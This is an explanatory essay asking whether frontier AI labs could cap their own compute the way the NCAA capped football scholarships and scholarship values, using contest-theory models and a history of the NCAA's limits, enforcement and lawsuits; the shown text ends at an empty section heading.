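# Could AI labs cap their own computing power the way the NCAA capped scholarships?

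## How a cap on one input is meant to stop a spending race

An input cap is a limit that competitors place on something they use to compete, such as staff, scholarships or computing power, rather than on what they produce or charge. It is usually meant to stop a spending race, in which each rival spends more to get ahead, the extra spending largely cancels out, and no rival can stop alone. American colleges kept such a cap on athletic scholarships for about half a century. AI companies could in principle cap the computing power they put into new models. The idea has some urgency because in September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies publicly supported slowing the development of AI capabilities, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026).

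### Colleges, labs and compute

American colleges govern their sports through the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), founded in 1906. Its members are the colleges and the conferences, or leagues, in which they play, and a staff in Indianapolis supports them, according to the NCAA. About 1,100 schools belong. They field more than 500,000 athletes and award nearly $4 billion a year in athletic scholarships, according to the NCAA's *Overview*. Members' representatives propose rules and the members decide which to adopt, so colleges that compete for the same athletes also vote on how much any of them may offer. In Division I, the highest of three levels of competition, the schools of four conferences (the Atlantic Coast, Big Ten, Big 12 and Southeastern) can vote on certain kinds of rules by themselves, and the other schools can choose whether to follow those rules.

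A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable at the time. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They compete for customers, researchers, investors' money and chips, and no organization has the power over them that the NCAA has over its members.

Compute means the computing work that AI chips do, or the stock of chips able to do it. The work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Engineers give a chip's speed in FLOP per second and the size of a training run in total FLOP. During a training run, which is long, thousands of chips adjust a model's internal numbers until the model performs well on its training material. If 10,000 chips each do 400 trillion useful operations a second for 90 days, the run takes about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Developing a model also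 takes a good deal of computing outside that run, including small experiments to test methods, failed runs, and the generation of training data.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, divides a lab's compute among serving customers, capability research (which includes training) and safety research. All three use the same chips, so time spent on one is unavailable to the others. Gan's worked scenario assumes that half of a lab's compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and the rest to customers. A cap meant to slow AI development would limit only capability research, which makes it harder to write than a limit on scholarships.

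### A contest for a prize of 100

The simplest model of a spending race works like a raffle. Each dollar buys one ticket, the losers get nothing back, and each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of the tickets. Lagziel (2025) gives the standard version of the model and credits it to the economist Gordon Tullock.

Take two equal rivals and a prize worth 100. If one spends x and the other spends y, the first can expect to net

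100 · x / (x + y) − x.

Each rival gains by spending more until the last unit of money adds exactly one unit of expected prize. Setting the derivative of the first term equal to one gives 100 · y / (x + y)² = 1. The rivals are alike, so x = y, the condition simplifies to 100 / (4x) = 1, and each spends 25. Each wins half the time, which is worth 50, and nets 25 on average. Together they spend 50, half of the prize. The total rises with more rivals, and six equal ones would spend about 83.

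If the two agree to spend no more than 10 each, both will spend the full 10, because at that level one more unit of money would still bring in 2.5. Their odds stay even, and each nets 40 instead of 25.

Both rivals do better spending 10 each than 25 each, but they need an agreement to stay at 10 because each could gain by secretly spending more. Suppose one rival keeps to 10 and the other spends x, the amount that maximizes its own net gain. The condition becomes 100 · 10 / (x + 10)² = 1, so x + 10 is the square root of 1,000, about 31.6, and the cheat spends about 21.6. It wins 68 percent of the time and nets about 46.8, compared with 40 if it had kept to the agreement. The rival that kept its word nets about 21.6.

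The situation is a prisoner's dilemma, which is easiest to see when each rival can choose only 10 or 25. Each cell gives A's net gain and then B's.

| | B keeps to 10 | B spends 25 |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to 10 | 40 and 40 | 18.6 and 46.4 |
| A spends 25 | 46.4 and 18.6 | 25 and 25 |

A and B each do better by spending 25, whatever the other does. Each therefore ends up with 25, although both would prefer 40. Good intentions do not help much, because a rival that holds back out of decency while the other spends 25 gets the worst result in the table.

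A large enough penalty can deter cheating. Cheating raises the net gain from 40 to about 46.8, so the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, must exceed about 6.8. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the fine must be above 13.5. If they catch one in ten, it must be above 67, which is more than the total net gain from cheating.

The temptation to cheat also grows as the cap gets tighter, so a tighter cap needs stronger enforcement. For a cap of c (up to 25), the gain from cheating is 2(5 − √c)². A cap of 20 saves each rival 5, and the gain from cheating is about 0.6. A cap of 5 saves each rival 20, but the gain from cheating rises to about 15.3.

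When rivals compete repeatedly, the return of the spending race can serve as the penalty for cheating. A college that gains 6.8 by cheating this season, and brings back unlimited spending as a result, loses 15 every season after that. Colleges compete every year, but AI labs may be competing for something closer to a single prize. A lab that expects cheating to give it a decisive lead has little reason to fear a renewed spending race.

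### Adding an input that nobody caps

Colleges win games with coaches and stadiums as well as scholarships, and labs improve models with talent and data as well as compute. In a model with two inputs, x is the capped input, y is another input, and each rival's chance of winning is its share of total *effective effort*, which x and y produce together. The cap's effect then depends on how well y can substitute for x.

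If x and y are perfect substitutes, effective effort is x + y. If each rival had been spending its whole 25 on x, a cap of 10 on x saves neither of them any money, even though both obey it. At the cap, one more unit of money spent on y still returns 2.5, so each rival adds 15 of y, which brings total effort back to 25. This movement of money from a capped input to an uncapped one is called displacement. It is smaller if y is a poor substitute. When a unit of y adds only half as much effective effort as a unit of x, each rival adds just 5 of y.

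In an intermediate case, effective effort equals x to the power 0.6 times y to the power 0.4. Both inputs are necessary, though more of one can make up for less of the other. Without a cap, each rival divides its spending of 25 in proportion to the exponents, with 15 on x and 10 on y. Under a cap of 10 on x, the return on one more unit of y is 25 × 0.4 / y, which does not depend on x. Each rival therefore still spends 10 on y and saves 5 overall. The return on y is unchanged because the cap reduces both rivals' effort in the same proportion, which cancels out of the odds.

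When the two inputs are strong complements, capping one also saves money on the other. For example, if x and y are useful only in a fixed ratio of 3 to 2, a rival limited to 10 units of x has no use for more than 6.7 units of y.

| How the inputs combine | x and y before the cap | x and y with x capped at 10 | Saved by each rival | Saved per unit cut from x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 25 and 0 | 10 and 15 | 0 | 0 |
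| y does half the work of x | 25 and 0 | 10 and 5 | 10 | 0.7 |
| x to the 0.6 times y to the 0.4 | 15 and 10 | 10 and 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Fixed ratio of 3 to 2 | 15 and 10 | 10 and 6.7 | 8.3 | 1.7 |

*Multi-activity contests* (Arbatskaya and Mialon, 2010) analyzes the intermediate case in general, for two rivals with any number of inputs, whose costs may differ. When the rivals are equally good at using an input, restricting it does not change their spending on the others and makes both better off. Each may still gain by breaking the agreement, and the incentive is strongest when the prize is large, the cap is tight, and the capped input is cheap and influential. In the example above, the first unit of money spent over the cap returns 1.5 units. The paper's comparison uses a cap so small that the input hardly affects the contest, so it fits a near-ban better than a moderate limit.

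Unequal rivals complicate this. Suppose A pays half of what B pays for x, as a lab that designs its own chips might. Before the restriction, each rival spends 9.6 on y. Restricting x removes A's edge and makes the contest closer, which raises each rival's spending on y to 10. This small displacement comes from the closer match, not from any similarity between the two inputs. By the same formulas, A nets 40 with the restriction and 36 without it, so it still prefers the restriction. But if A paid only a quarter of B's price, it would net about 48.5 without the restriction and would have reason to refuse it.

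### Can a cap raise total spending?

It can, under particular conditions. *Caps on Political Lobbying*, a 1998 paper by the economists Che and Gale, models two lobbyists who want the same favour but value it differently. Unlike in the raffle, whoever spends more wins for certain, but the loser still gets nothing back.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the stronger lobbyist and 50 to the weaker. Without a cap, neither can settle on a fixed bid, because a rival who knew the amount would bid just above it. Both therefore vary their bids at random, and the weaker one stays out half the time. On average the stronger spends 25 and the weaker 12.5, or 37.5 in total, and the stronger wins three times in four.

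With a cap of 24, the stronger lobbyist can no longer scare the other off by threatening to bid higher. The weaker one can secure at least a tie by spending 24, and an even chance at something it values at 50 is worth 25. So it spends 24 every time, as does its rival, and the total rises to 48. In this example, any cap between 18.75 and 25 raises the total, a cap below 18.75 lowers it, and one between 25 and 50 leaves the average unchanged. Che and Gale point out that the same could happen in research and development, where limiting each firm's spending might increase the total and bring the innovation sooner. That would defeat the purpose of a compute cap meant to slow development.

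This should worry anyone designing a cap less than it first seems to, because the result that a cap can raise total spending depends heavily on the top spender being certain to win. Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, shows that this result does not carry over to the raffle. Fu, Wu and Zhu (2023), in *Bid Caps in Noisy Contests*, find that with several contestants, when a higher bid does not guarantee a win, someone who wanted to maximize total spending would impose no cap. In the raffle with values of 100 and 50, a cap of 15 leads the weaker rival to spend a little more (12.4 instead of 11.1), but total spending falls from 33.3 to 27.4.

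The number of rivals also matters. *Bid Caps in Contests* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2016) finds that with very many contestants, a cap lowers total bids even if the top bidders are certain to win, provided the cost of bidding rises in proportion to the bid or more slowly. In a large field, everyone faces nearly the same competition, so a small change in the cap cannot suddenly bring a discouraged rival back in. Frontier labs are few and unequal, like the bidders in Che and Gale's model, where a cap can raise total spending. But research results are uncertain and some customers stay with the second-best model, so in that respect the labs' race is more like the raffle. It therefore seems possible, but not very probable, that a cap would raise the labs' total spending.

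Kaplan and Wettstein (2006), in a comment on *Caps on Political Lobbying*, studied a flexible cap, which lobbyists could exceed at an extra cost, either a punishment or a less efficient way of spending. They found that such a cap reduces bids. *Bid caps in large contests*, the published version of Olszewski and Siegel's work, finds that with many contestants, flexible caps lower bids but have essentially no effect on what the contestants pay in total, because the penalties and workarounds also cost money. A flexible cap on compute could therefore reduce how much compute labs use without reducing their total spending.

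In both versions of the contest, though, a cap can leave the stronger rival worse off. In Che and Gale's version, it nets 50 without a cap and 26 with a cap of 24. In the raffle, it nets 44.4 without a cap and 40 with a cap of 10, even though total spending falls by two fifths. Only a cap below about 5.6 would leave it better off than with no cap.

### When the race is dangerous as well as expensive

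The argument so far has treated the extra spending only as waste. The case for slowing AI rests mainly on danger, which changes the incentives. In Gan's model, each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab has at stake. Each lab gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the added risk.

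Gan's scenario has three labs and begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. If the labs race, they take 18 months from that point to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under the common rule that would serve the labs best as a group, they take 69 months, and research nearly halts, with 0.06 percent of compute. If only one lab slows to that level, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and risk falls by 27 percent as much as it would under a rule binding all three. Here too, labs have an incentive to cheat. When everyone complies, no lab's relative position changes, so a lab that secretly speeds up improves its odds.

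The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure from a published scenario, and sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs choose to put half their compute into research. Lowering the assumed chance of catastrophe to 25 percent shrinks the gap in risk between racing and the common rule from 69 percentage points to 21.

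Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful about restraint without outside enforcement. In their model, labs can speed up or pause at any moment and see what the other is doing, whereas Gan's labs fix their research shares once. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a shared risk of disaster appears only when the leading lab's capability runs ahead of it. If the danger is low, the labs race. If it is high enough, holding back is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, and a lab holds back if it expects its rival to do the same. That middle case is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, so an agreement there would depend less on fines.

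To hold back, a lab would still need to know what its rival can do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to keep up when each firm's newest capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time, because a firm can build a larger lead before the other can respond. Labs do hold unreleased models, so the hopeful result depends on someone being able to look inside the labs.

### What to ask of any cap

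The contest gives six questions to put to each case, whether the capped input is a scholarship, a coach's salary or a data center.

- What is counted? The model has a single x in a single unit. A college could count scholarships, athletes or dollars, and a lab could count chips, FLOP or money, and each choice leaves something different out.
- Who counts it? Rivals have good reason to look into each other's books and equally good reason to close their own. The chance of detection sets how large a fine has to be.
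- Where does the money go instead? The table of substitutes and complements runs from a cap that saves nothing to one that saves more than it cuts.
- What punishes cheating? It can be a fine, exclusion, or the return of the race, so long as the expected loss exceeds the gain.
- Who is outside? Take three equal rivals in the raffle. Without a cap each spends 22.2 and nets 11.1. If two of them agree on 10 and the third stays out, the outsider spends 24.7, wins 55 percent of the time and nets 30.6. The two members net 12.4 each, slightly more than before, and have given up the lead.
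- Who bears the cost? The 15 that each rival saves in the basic example is money that somebody else no longer receives. With scholarships that is the athletes. With compute it would be chipmakers and data-center owners, and customers might wait longer for better models. A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit prices, output or what they pay for inputs, and an input cap can be one even if its members sincerely want to end a wasteful race.

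## The NCAA's limits on the number of scholarships, 1973 to 2025

Before 1973 the NCAA set no national limit on how many football players a college could put on scholarship, so a wealthy athletic department could sign as many as it could pay for. *NCAA Scholarship Limits and Competitive Balance in College Football* (Sutter and Winkler, 2003) reports that the University of Pittsburgh gave 83 scholarships to the first recruiting class of its new coach, Johnny Majors. A team has 22 starters, 11 on offense and 11 on defense. The NCAA's members then voted to cap scholarships at the top level of the sport, and later voted twice to lower the cap.

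| Players on scholarship | New awards a year | Vote | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 30 | January 1973 | Phased in from 1974 |
| 95 | 30 | August 1975 | From 1977–78 |
| 85 | 25 | January 1991 | From 1992 |

### From 105 to 85

In 1971 a special NCAA committee recommended limits on the number of football and basketball scholarships, and the large football powers objected, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *NCAA proposals urge cost cuts mouthpiece*. A 1972 list of recommendations in NCAA News, the association's newspaper, also included aid based on financial need, a national procedure for accepting offers, and a one-year maximum term for each award. The January 1973 convention adopted the limits on the number of scholarships and the one-year term and rejected the rest, according to *Rice's Alan Chapman Elected Association President* (NCAA News, 1973). Each college could make 30 new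 football awards a year and continue 75 others.

The first limit exempted every player who had entered college by the autumn of 1973, and the NCAA told its members that they could work up to the new numbers instead of cutting down to them. The last exempt players would normally have been seniors in 1976–77, so few squads can have consisted entirely of players who counted toward the limit before 1977–78, when the next limit took effect.

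Press reports from the NCAA's special convention in Chicago in 1975 put that next limit at 95, among them a wire story in the Naples Daily News, *NCAA Execs Take Action To Encounter Money Crisis* (1975). The NCAA's *Timeline* dates the convention to August 14 and 15. *Marking History* (5count4, 2025), a newsletter article about college golf, gives the limit as 90. That figure probably comes from an economy meeting in Kansas City that April, whose delegates recommended 90, according to NCAA News' *Economy Amendments Deadline June 15 for Special Convention* (1975). Their recommendation then went to the Chicago convention. Colleges had to start reducing their numbers at once and comply fully by 1977–78, according to the University Daily Kansan's *Coaches criticize stifling NCAA regulation* (1975). This is why some accounts date the limit to 1975 and others to 1977.

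NCAA members kept the limit of 95 scholarships despite an early backlash. The Chicago convention had also restricted how many players a team could bring to a game, and the University of Alabama sued. A federal judge raised the limit for visiting teams from 48 to 60, and in January 1976 the members abolished squad limits. At the same meeting they rejected several proposals to raise the number of scholarships, as NCAA News reported in *Delegates Complete Assignments, Keep Key Economy Limitations* (1976).

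Further cuts were harder to pass. A special convention in 1987 defeated or sent for study all but two of the proposed scholarship cuts, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *No Place to Cut*. By January 1991 the college presidents had taken charge, and their cost-cutting proposals passed easily on the first day of voting, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. The vote to reduce football scholarships from 95 to 85 was closer, 59 to 43.

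### Cost, parity and women's sports

Cost was the stated reason for the 1975 convention, but the cut in football saved little. According to the wire story, the new limits would save about $25,000 a year in football and $7,500 in basketball, or $2,500 for each scholarship removed. By comparison, Oregon State University's athletic department had lost $130,000 in 1973–74. In Sports Illustrated's *Same old song* (1975), Frank Broyles, the football coach at Arkansas, complained that his squad was already down to 103 because players dropped out, got injured or got married. The new limit therefore meant eight fewer scholarships for Arkansas rather than the full ten.

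The members had stronger options. Stephen Horn, the president of Long Beach State, proposed a limit of 65, which at the same $2,500 each would have saved a school with a full squad $100,000. He won very little support. A study by the Mid-American Conference found that awarding aid according to need could cut scholarship costs by as much as 40 percent, but the convention only asked for more study. The convention cut football scholarships by 9.5 percent, basketball scholarships by almost 17 percent and scholarships in the sports that brought in little money by 40 percent. This suggests that the members wanted to save money without risking the sport that earned most of their revenue.

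More NCAA members were adding football than dropping it. NCAA News' *Surprising Statistic* (1975) counted 25 members that had started or revived varsity football since 1970 and 20 that had stopped. The Kansan also put the number of dropped teams at 20 in five years.

Another hope was parity, meaning closer competition between strong and weak teams. Sports Illustrated, in *They were unable to reach agreement on divorce* (1973), expected the first limit to spread players more evenly, because a player Alabama had no room for would play somewhere else.

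The third motive people often give is Title IX, the law that bans sex discrimination in education programs that receive federal money. By 1975 it was adding to the financial pressure, but it cannot explain where the limits came from, because the committee recommended them in 1971 and President Nixon did not sign the law until June 1972. The Title IX regulations took effect on July 21, 1975, less than a month before the Chicago convention, and called for athletic scholarships in proportion to the number of men and women taking part. James Barratt, Oregon State's athletic director, resigned that August and named Title IX as a principal cause. His university's budget for women's sports had grown from $1,000 to $122,000 in four years.

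Sutter and Winkler write that the limits came before equality for women was a concern in college sports. That claim is too strong for 1975, but the limits did not direct any of the savings to women. NCAA rules did not yet apply to women's teams, and the January 1976 convention chose not to change that. In 1987 Donna Lopiano, who ran women's athletics at the University of Texas, helped lead the campaign against scholarship cuts.

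### What counted as one scholarship

The NCAA counted scholarships in two ways. In football, a player who received any athletic aid counted as one full scholarship against the limit, so a college had little reason to offer partial ones. The NCAA also capped the value of a full scholarship, which covered tuition, fees, room, board and books.

In most other sports, a college divided each athlete's aid by the value of a full scholarship, and the sum of these fractions could not exceed the NCAA's limit for that sport. Baseball's limit, for example, was 11.7 scholarships, which a coach could divide among 26 players by giving each 45 percent of a full scholarship.

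The NCAA had to choose a scholarship limit for every sport, and that caused resentment. Ed Gagnier of Iowa State, who chaired the gymnastics rules committee, objected in a letter to NCAA News, printed in *ACT Survey Shows Lettermen Are Graduated at High Rate* (1975). He wrote that hockey might matter more in the East and gymnastics in the West, and asked who was to decide that one deserved better treatment than the other.

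Football also had the yearly limit of 25 new scholarships. Four classes of 25 make 100 players, so a college that filled every class had to lose 15 of them to stay within the total limit of 85. The total limit held down the cost of a squad. The yearly limit did not lower that cost further, as Sutter and Winkler point out, but it did control how fast a team could rebuild. A later proposal in the NCAA rulebook would have loosened the yearly limit to 50 new players over two years, with no more than 30 in either year.

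Walk-ons, who join a team without a scholarship, did not count toward the limit, and a college could have as many as it liked. A rule change dated August 2020 also excluded merit awards unrelated to athletics, but such an award could still make a football or basketball player count. Without that exception, a college could presumably have used academic scholarships to get around the limit in those two sports.

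When the NCAA lowered a limit, athletes who already had scholarships kept them, and the college could not make new awards until enough of them had left. The cut therefore affected the next recruits. The limit for men's golf went from eight scholarships to five in 1975. According to 5count4, Georgia had no golfers graduating that year, so a local player named Griff Moody could not join the team. He went to Wake Forest instead and later transferred to Georgia.

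The rulebook was long, but scholarships were simple to count. A scholarship is a formal award by one college to one named student for a fixed period. The college has to keep a record of it to pay it, and the player is then listed on a roster and plays in public. Sutter and Winkler note that athletes on scholarship in other sports could not play football, so a college could not hide a football player in another sport's total. They conclude that the NCAA could easily count the awards and that poor enforcement is unlikely to explain the limits' effects.

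That mattered because the NCAA had only nine enforcement staff for about 700 colleges in September 1975, even after adding four. The NCAA could also punish colleges by cutting the number of scholarships they could award. After Mississippi State broke recruiting and other rules, the infractions committee took away five of its 30 new football scholarships for 1976–77. Michigan State lost ten for the same year and five for the next, even though the NCAA's president, John Fuzak, came from Michigan State.

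### Whether the limits evened out competition

Sutter and Winkler describe each scholarship as a draw from an urn of high school players. Nobody can be sure how an 18-year-old will develop, so a college with more draws is more likely to end up with a good team. A limit takes draws away from the strongest colleges and sends some of their recruits elsewhere, which should help weaker colleges. But a weak college gets less promising recruits, so it may need more draws than a strong one to find a good player for each position. In theory, then, a limit could either narrow or widen the gap between strong and weak colleges.

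The study used the final Associated Press polls of sportswriters to compare the 20 seasons before 1977 with the 20 seasons starting in 1982. It left out the years between as a transition.

| Measure | 1957–1976 | 1982–2001 | Competition became |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average winning margin, in points | 16.2 | 17.2 | Less even |
| Spread of winning percentages (1 = pure chance) | 1.41 | 1.59 | Less even |
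| Different teams in the top 20 | 79 | 68 | Less even |
| Different teams in the top 10 | 47 | 52 | More even |
| Different conference champions | 36 | 35 | About the same |

The second measure divides the actual spread of winning percentages by the spread expected if coin tosses decided every game. In an 11-game season, coin tosses would give a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. The actual standard deviation rose from about 21 points to 24.

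Freshmen also became eligible to play in 1972, and in 1984 the Supreme Court ended the NCAA's control of football television contracts, which had limited how often the top teams appeared. Sutter and Winkler allowed for these changes, the number of teams and any long-run trend when they estimated the effect of the 95 and 85 limits on eight measures of balance since 1946. Only four of the 16 estimates clearly showed closer competition. The 85 limit was associated with about eight more teams passing through the top 20 in any five-year period. The simple comparison in the table shows a decline instead, which in the model is part of a longer trend. Within a single season, both limits were associated with a wider gap between winners and losers. Freshman eligibility had a more consistent effect than either limit, and it helped the strong teams.

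These estimates cannot separate the effect of a limit from the effects of other changes in the same years that the model leaves out. Sutter and Winkler also treat 1977 as the start of scholarship limits, although the members had adopted a looser limit of 105 in 1973. The safest reading is that the limits may have let a few more colleges into the rankings but did not make football noticeably more equal.

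One reason may be that a limit of 85 was still too high to constrain strong teams. Dan Wolken made this argument in a 2018 USA Today column, *NCAA Should Cap Scholarships to Even Field*. He wrote that no more than 45 or 50 players normally had a meaningful part in a game, so the best teams had room to stockpile talent and make mistakes. He proposed a limit of 70, with 20 new players a year, but acknowledged that the data on earlier cuts were unclear.

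The limits may instead have hurt strong and weak teams about equally. In the previous section's raffle model, an equal cut in effort likewise leaves the odds unchanged and saves everyone money. Sutter and Winkler think the limits' effects are consistent with the purpose of holding down spending. They also note that the economists Robert Frank and Philip Cook praised the limits in 1995 as a successful agreement to prevent a costly arms race.

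### The case that limits protect the powerful

Some people at the 1975 convention expected the limits to protect the established teams. Chuck Neinas, the commissioner of the Big Eight conference, said that the limits would not hurt Nebraska or Oklahoma but would stop other schools from improving. "They've legislated away hope," he told Sports Illustrated. Neinas had his own reasons to object, because his conference earned more than 80 percent of its athletic income from football and had to recruit far from home. But J. D. Morgan, the athletic director at UCLA, made a similar point against his own school's interest. He said that each new rule hurt schools in thinly populated areas and helped schools like his.

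Pittsburgh is the best example of what the limits prevented. Majors's 83 recruits entered in 1973, in the last class exempt from the new rules. Over four seasons they won 33 games, lost 13 and tied one, and in 1976 Pittsburgh won the national championship. With a limit of 30 new scholarships a year, signing that many players would have taken three years, and the first would have been almost ready to leave by the time the last had settled in. A famous team has less need to gamble on so many recruits. It can also attract better walk-ons, who don't use up scholarships, because it offers them a good chance to win and to appear on television. Sutter and Winkler mention Nebraska, which had a strong walk-on tradition and won at least nine games every year from 1969 to 2001.

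If the limits protected powerful teams, those teams should have voted for them, but there is little evidence of how they voted. No roll call survives for the limit of 95 scholarships. The first roll-call vote in the NCAA's history, in January 1976, was on a proposal to base aid on need. It lost in Division I by 120 votes to 112, after a show of paddles had ended in a tie at 119. Colleges on the coasts and in the Northeast generally favored it, and those in the South, the Midwest and the Mountain states opposed it. But the proposal concerned the cost of each scholarship, so the vote doesn't show which colleges wanted fewer scholarships.

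The 1991 vote on the limit of 85 scholarships is more useful to examine, and Sutter and Winkler analyzed it. They gave each college points for its places in the final rankings, from 20 for first place down to one for twentieth. Over the previous ten seasons, colleges that voted for the lower limit averaged 22.2 points and those against averaged 18.3. Since the rankings began in 1936, the two groups' averages were almost identical, at 105.4 and 105.1. After they allowed for other differences between the colleges, recent success still made a yes vote more likely, but only at a loose standard of statistical significance.

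However, members of the major conferences were more likely to vote *no*, as were public universities and colleges with high tuition. Michigan and Tennessee voted for the cut although their conferences, the Big Ten and the Southeastern, voted against it. Sutter and Winkler reject the idea that weak colleges pushed the limit through to make competition more even, and the vote gives that idea little support. Nor does the vote show that powerful colleges conspired to pass the limit. A college that was already winning may have seen the cut as a way to save money and keep winning.

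Research on the NCAA's enforcement also suggests that rules which apply equally to everyone can favor those who were ahead when the rules began. Sutter and Winkler report that the economist E. Woodrow Eckard found in 1998 that competition became less balanced after 1952, when the NCAA gained the means to punish rule-breakers. They also cite a 1988 study which found that investigators tended to target teams whose records had improved. Neither finding concerns the number of scholarships.

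### Two lawsuits over the number

Walk-on football players, who had no scholarships, had the most reason to object to the limit but no vote on it. In 2004 a group of them sued the NCAA in federal court in Seattle. They argued that the colleges had broken antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, by agreeing to limit each team to 85 scholarships, and that the players would have had scholarships without the limit. The judge let the claim proceed in 2005 but refused in 2006 to let the players sue as a class. Each player would have had to show that his own college would have picked him for one of the extra scholarships, perhaps ahead of other walk-ons on the same team. A claim for one player's tuition could hardly pay for an antitrust case, and the suit ended without a decision on whether the limit was legal.

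Joseph Agnew of Rice University and Patrick Courtney of North Carolina A&T lost their football scholarships after injuries. They challenged the limits on the number of scholarships together with the one-year term that NCAA members had adopted in 1973, arguing that in a free market colleges would have offered them scholarships lasting until they graduated.

In 2012 the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the dismissal of their case, *Agnew v. NCAA*. Plaintiffs in this kind of antitrust case must identify a market that the agreement harms, and the complaint had focused on a market for bachelor's degrees. The judges thought a market for the athletes' labor was plausible, but the complaint had not properly described one. They also wrote that limits on the number and length of scholarships were not obviously necessary to keep college sports amateur, so the NCAA could not count on the favorable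 presumption that courts gave to its eligibility rules. The NCAA won because of how the players had drafted their complaint, and later plaintiffs could get a fair idea from the opinion of how to draft a better one.

Division I's limits on the number of scholarships lasted until 2025, when a legal settlement replaced them. Division II, the middle level of competition, kept its limits. The 1975 convention had limited Division II schools to 60 scholarships across all men's sports other than football and basketball, and that limit was still in the rules when the NCAA published a proposal to abolish it from August 2027.

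## The NCAA's ceiling on what a scholarship could be worth, 1948 to 2021

The NCAA's members set a lasting ceiling on the value of a scholarship in 1956, after an earlier attempt had collapsed. They first set a national limit on the number of football scholarships 17 years later. The ceiling on value was harder to police than the limit on number, because a supporter of the team could hand a player an envelope of cash.

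At its founding, the NCAA held that athletes should receive nothing. Its 1906 bylaws barred any student who took money for playing, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston* (2021). The association had no way to enforce the ban. *O'Bannon v. NCAA* (2015), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cites a 1929 study that found improper inducements at 81 of 112 colleges. It also quotes C. A. Richmond, the president of Union College, who in 1921 compared the competition for players to "the contest in dreadnoughts", the race to build battleships before the First World War.

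By the 1930s, colleges disagreed about athletic scholarships. Southern conferences approved open athletic scholarships. The Big Ten and the Pacific Coast Conference rejected them but found their players jobs, some of which involved little work. The northern and western colleges accused the southern ones of professionalism, and the southern colleges accused them of hypocrisy in return (Oriard, 2012, *NCAA Academic Reform*).

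### The Sanity Code and the vote of 1950

In January 1948, NCAA members adopted rules that became known as the Sanity Code. A college could pay an athlete's tuition, but only on terms open to other students, and could not pay him for athletic ability. He could also have one free meal a day in season, and any part-time job had to be real, according to Time's *What Price Football?*. Some people saw the code as an honest replacement for secret payments. The economist Andrew Zimbalist, whom the U.S. Supreme Court quotes, reports that others thought the NCAA had begun to behave as an effective cartel.

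*NCAA answers call to reform* (Brown, 1999) reports that a committee of three examined 20 suspected violations in the first year and brought seven colleges before the convention of January 1950. They were Virginia, Maryland, Virginia Military Institute, Virginia Polytechnic Institute, The Citadel, Boston College and Villanova. The NCAA had sent its members a questionnaire about how they were following the code, and according to Time, these seven were annoyed enough to answer truthfully. The Citadel resigned before the convention met, saying it would not "lie to stay in the association".

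The only penalty was expulsion, which required a two-thirds majority. The convention voted 111 to 93 for expulsion, 25 votes short of that majority, and another 36 colleges did not answer the roll call.

Many of the delegates voting on expulsion came from colleges that also broke the code. The Harvard Crimson's sports column, *Egg in Your Beer*, imagined one of them wondering how the investigators had missed his school. The Daily Tar Heel (1950) reported that two days before the vote, the three main southern conferences had agreed unanimously to support the four southern colleges on the list, and more than 40 delegates had stood up and promised to vote no. Arthur Bergstrom, who later ran the NCAA's enforcement program, told Brown that many colleges, especially in the South, had threatened to leave the association over the code. Expulsion would have shrunk the NCAA and released the offenders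 from its rules, and it would have hurt them only if other colleges had then stopped playing them.

The penalty was also the same for every offense. Wiles Hallock, a former NCAA official, called it "a price no one wanted to visit on a wrongdoer, regardless of the crime".

The 1950 vote showed that the chance of expulsion was close to zero. A modest penalty that members were willing to impose would have deterred more cheating than a ruinous one they would not impose. The seven colleges facing expulsion had also admitted what others hid, so expelling them would have taught members to lie on the next questionnaire.

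A year later the members voted 130 to 60 to return control of athletics to the colleges and their conferences, three more than they needed, according to the Daily Tar Heel (1951).

### Smaller penalties and a higher ceiling

The convention that gutted the Sanity Code also banned live telecasts of football for a year, and in January 1952 the members adopted a plan to limit telecasts. The NCAA, which already ran national championships, could now withhold valuable television appearances from a team as well as keep it out of the postseason. Later penalties included the loss of scholarships and assistant coaches. In a serious case, the NCAA could shut down a team for a season, as it did with Kentucky's basketball team in 1952–53 after supporters had paid players. A college could receive any of these penalties and remain a member.

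The members also stopped judging one another in a full convention. In 1952 they gave complaints to a nine-member committee, and in 1954 the Committee on Infractions, a smaller specialist body, replaced it. Even after the NCAA lost its television plan in 1984, it kept barring offenders from television.

In 1956 the members allowed scholarships for athletic ability but capped their value at a full scholarship, which the NCAA called a grant-in-aid. An athlete who took more lost the right to play, though he could add financial aid unrelated to sport as long as the total did not exceed the full cost of attending the college. The ceiling covered the same expenses everywhere, so a full grant was worth more at an expensive private college than at a cheap public one.

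The new ceiling let colleges give openly much of what some had already been giving athletes. That left less to gain by cheating, which is probably one reason the ceiling lasted. According to a 2018 opinion article in Sports Business Daily, the change came in 1957 and was meant to reduce the influence of supporters who secretly paid recruits. Walter Byers, who ran the NCAA at the time, later called the scholarships "a nationwide money-laundering scheme", because money that had come from supporters now reached athletes through the financial aid office.

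### The payments at Southern Methodist

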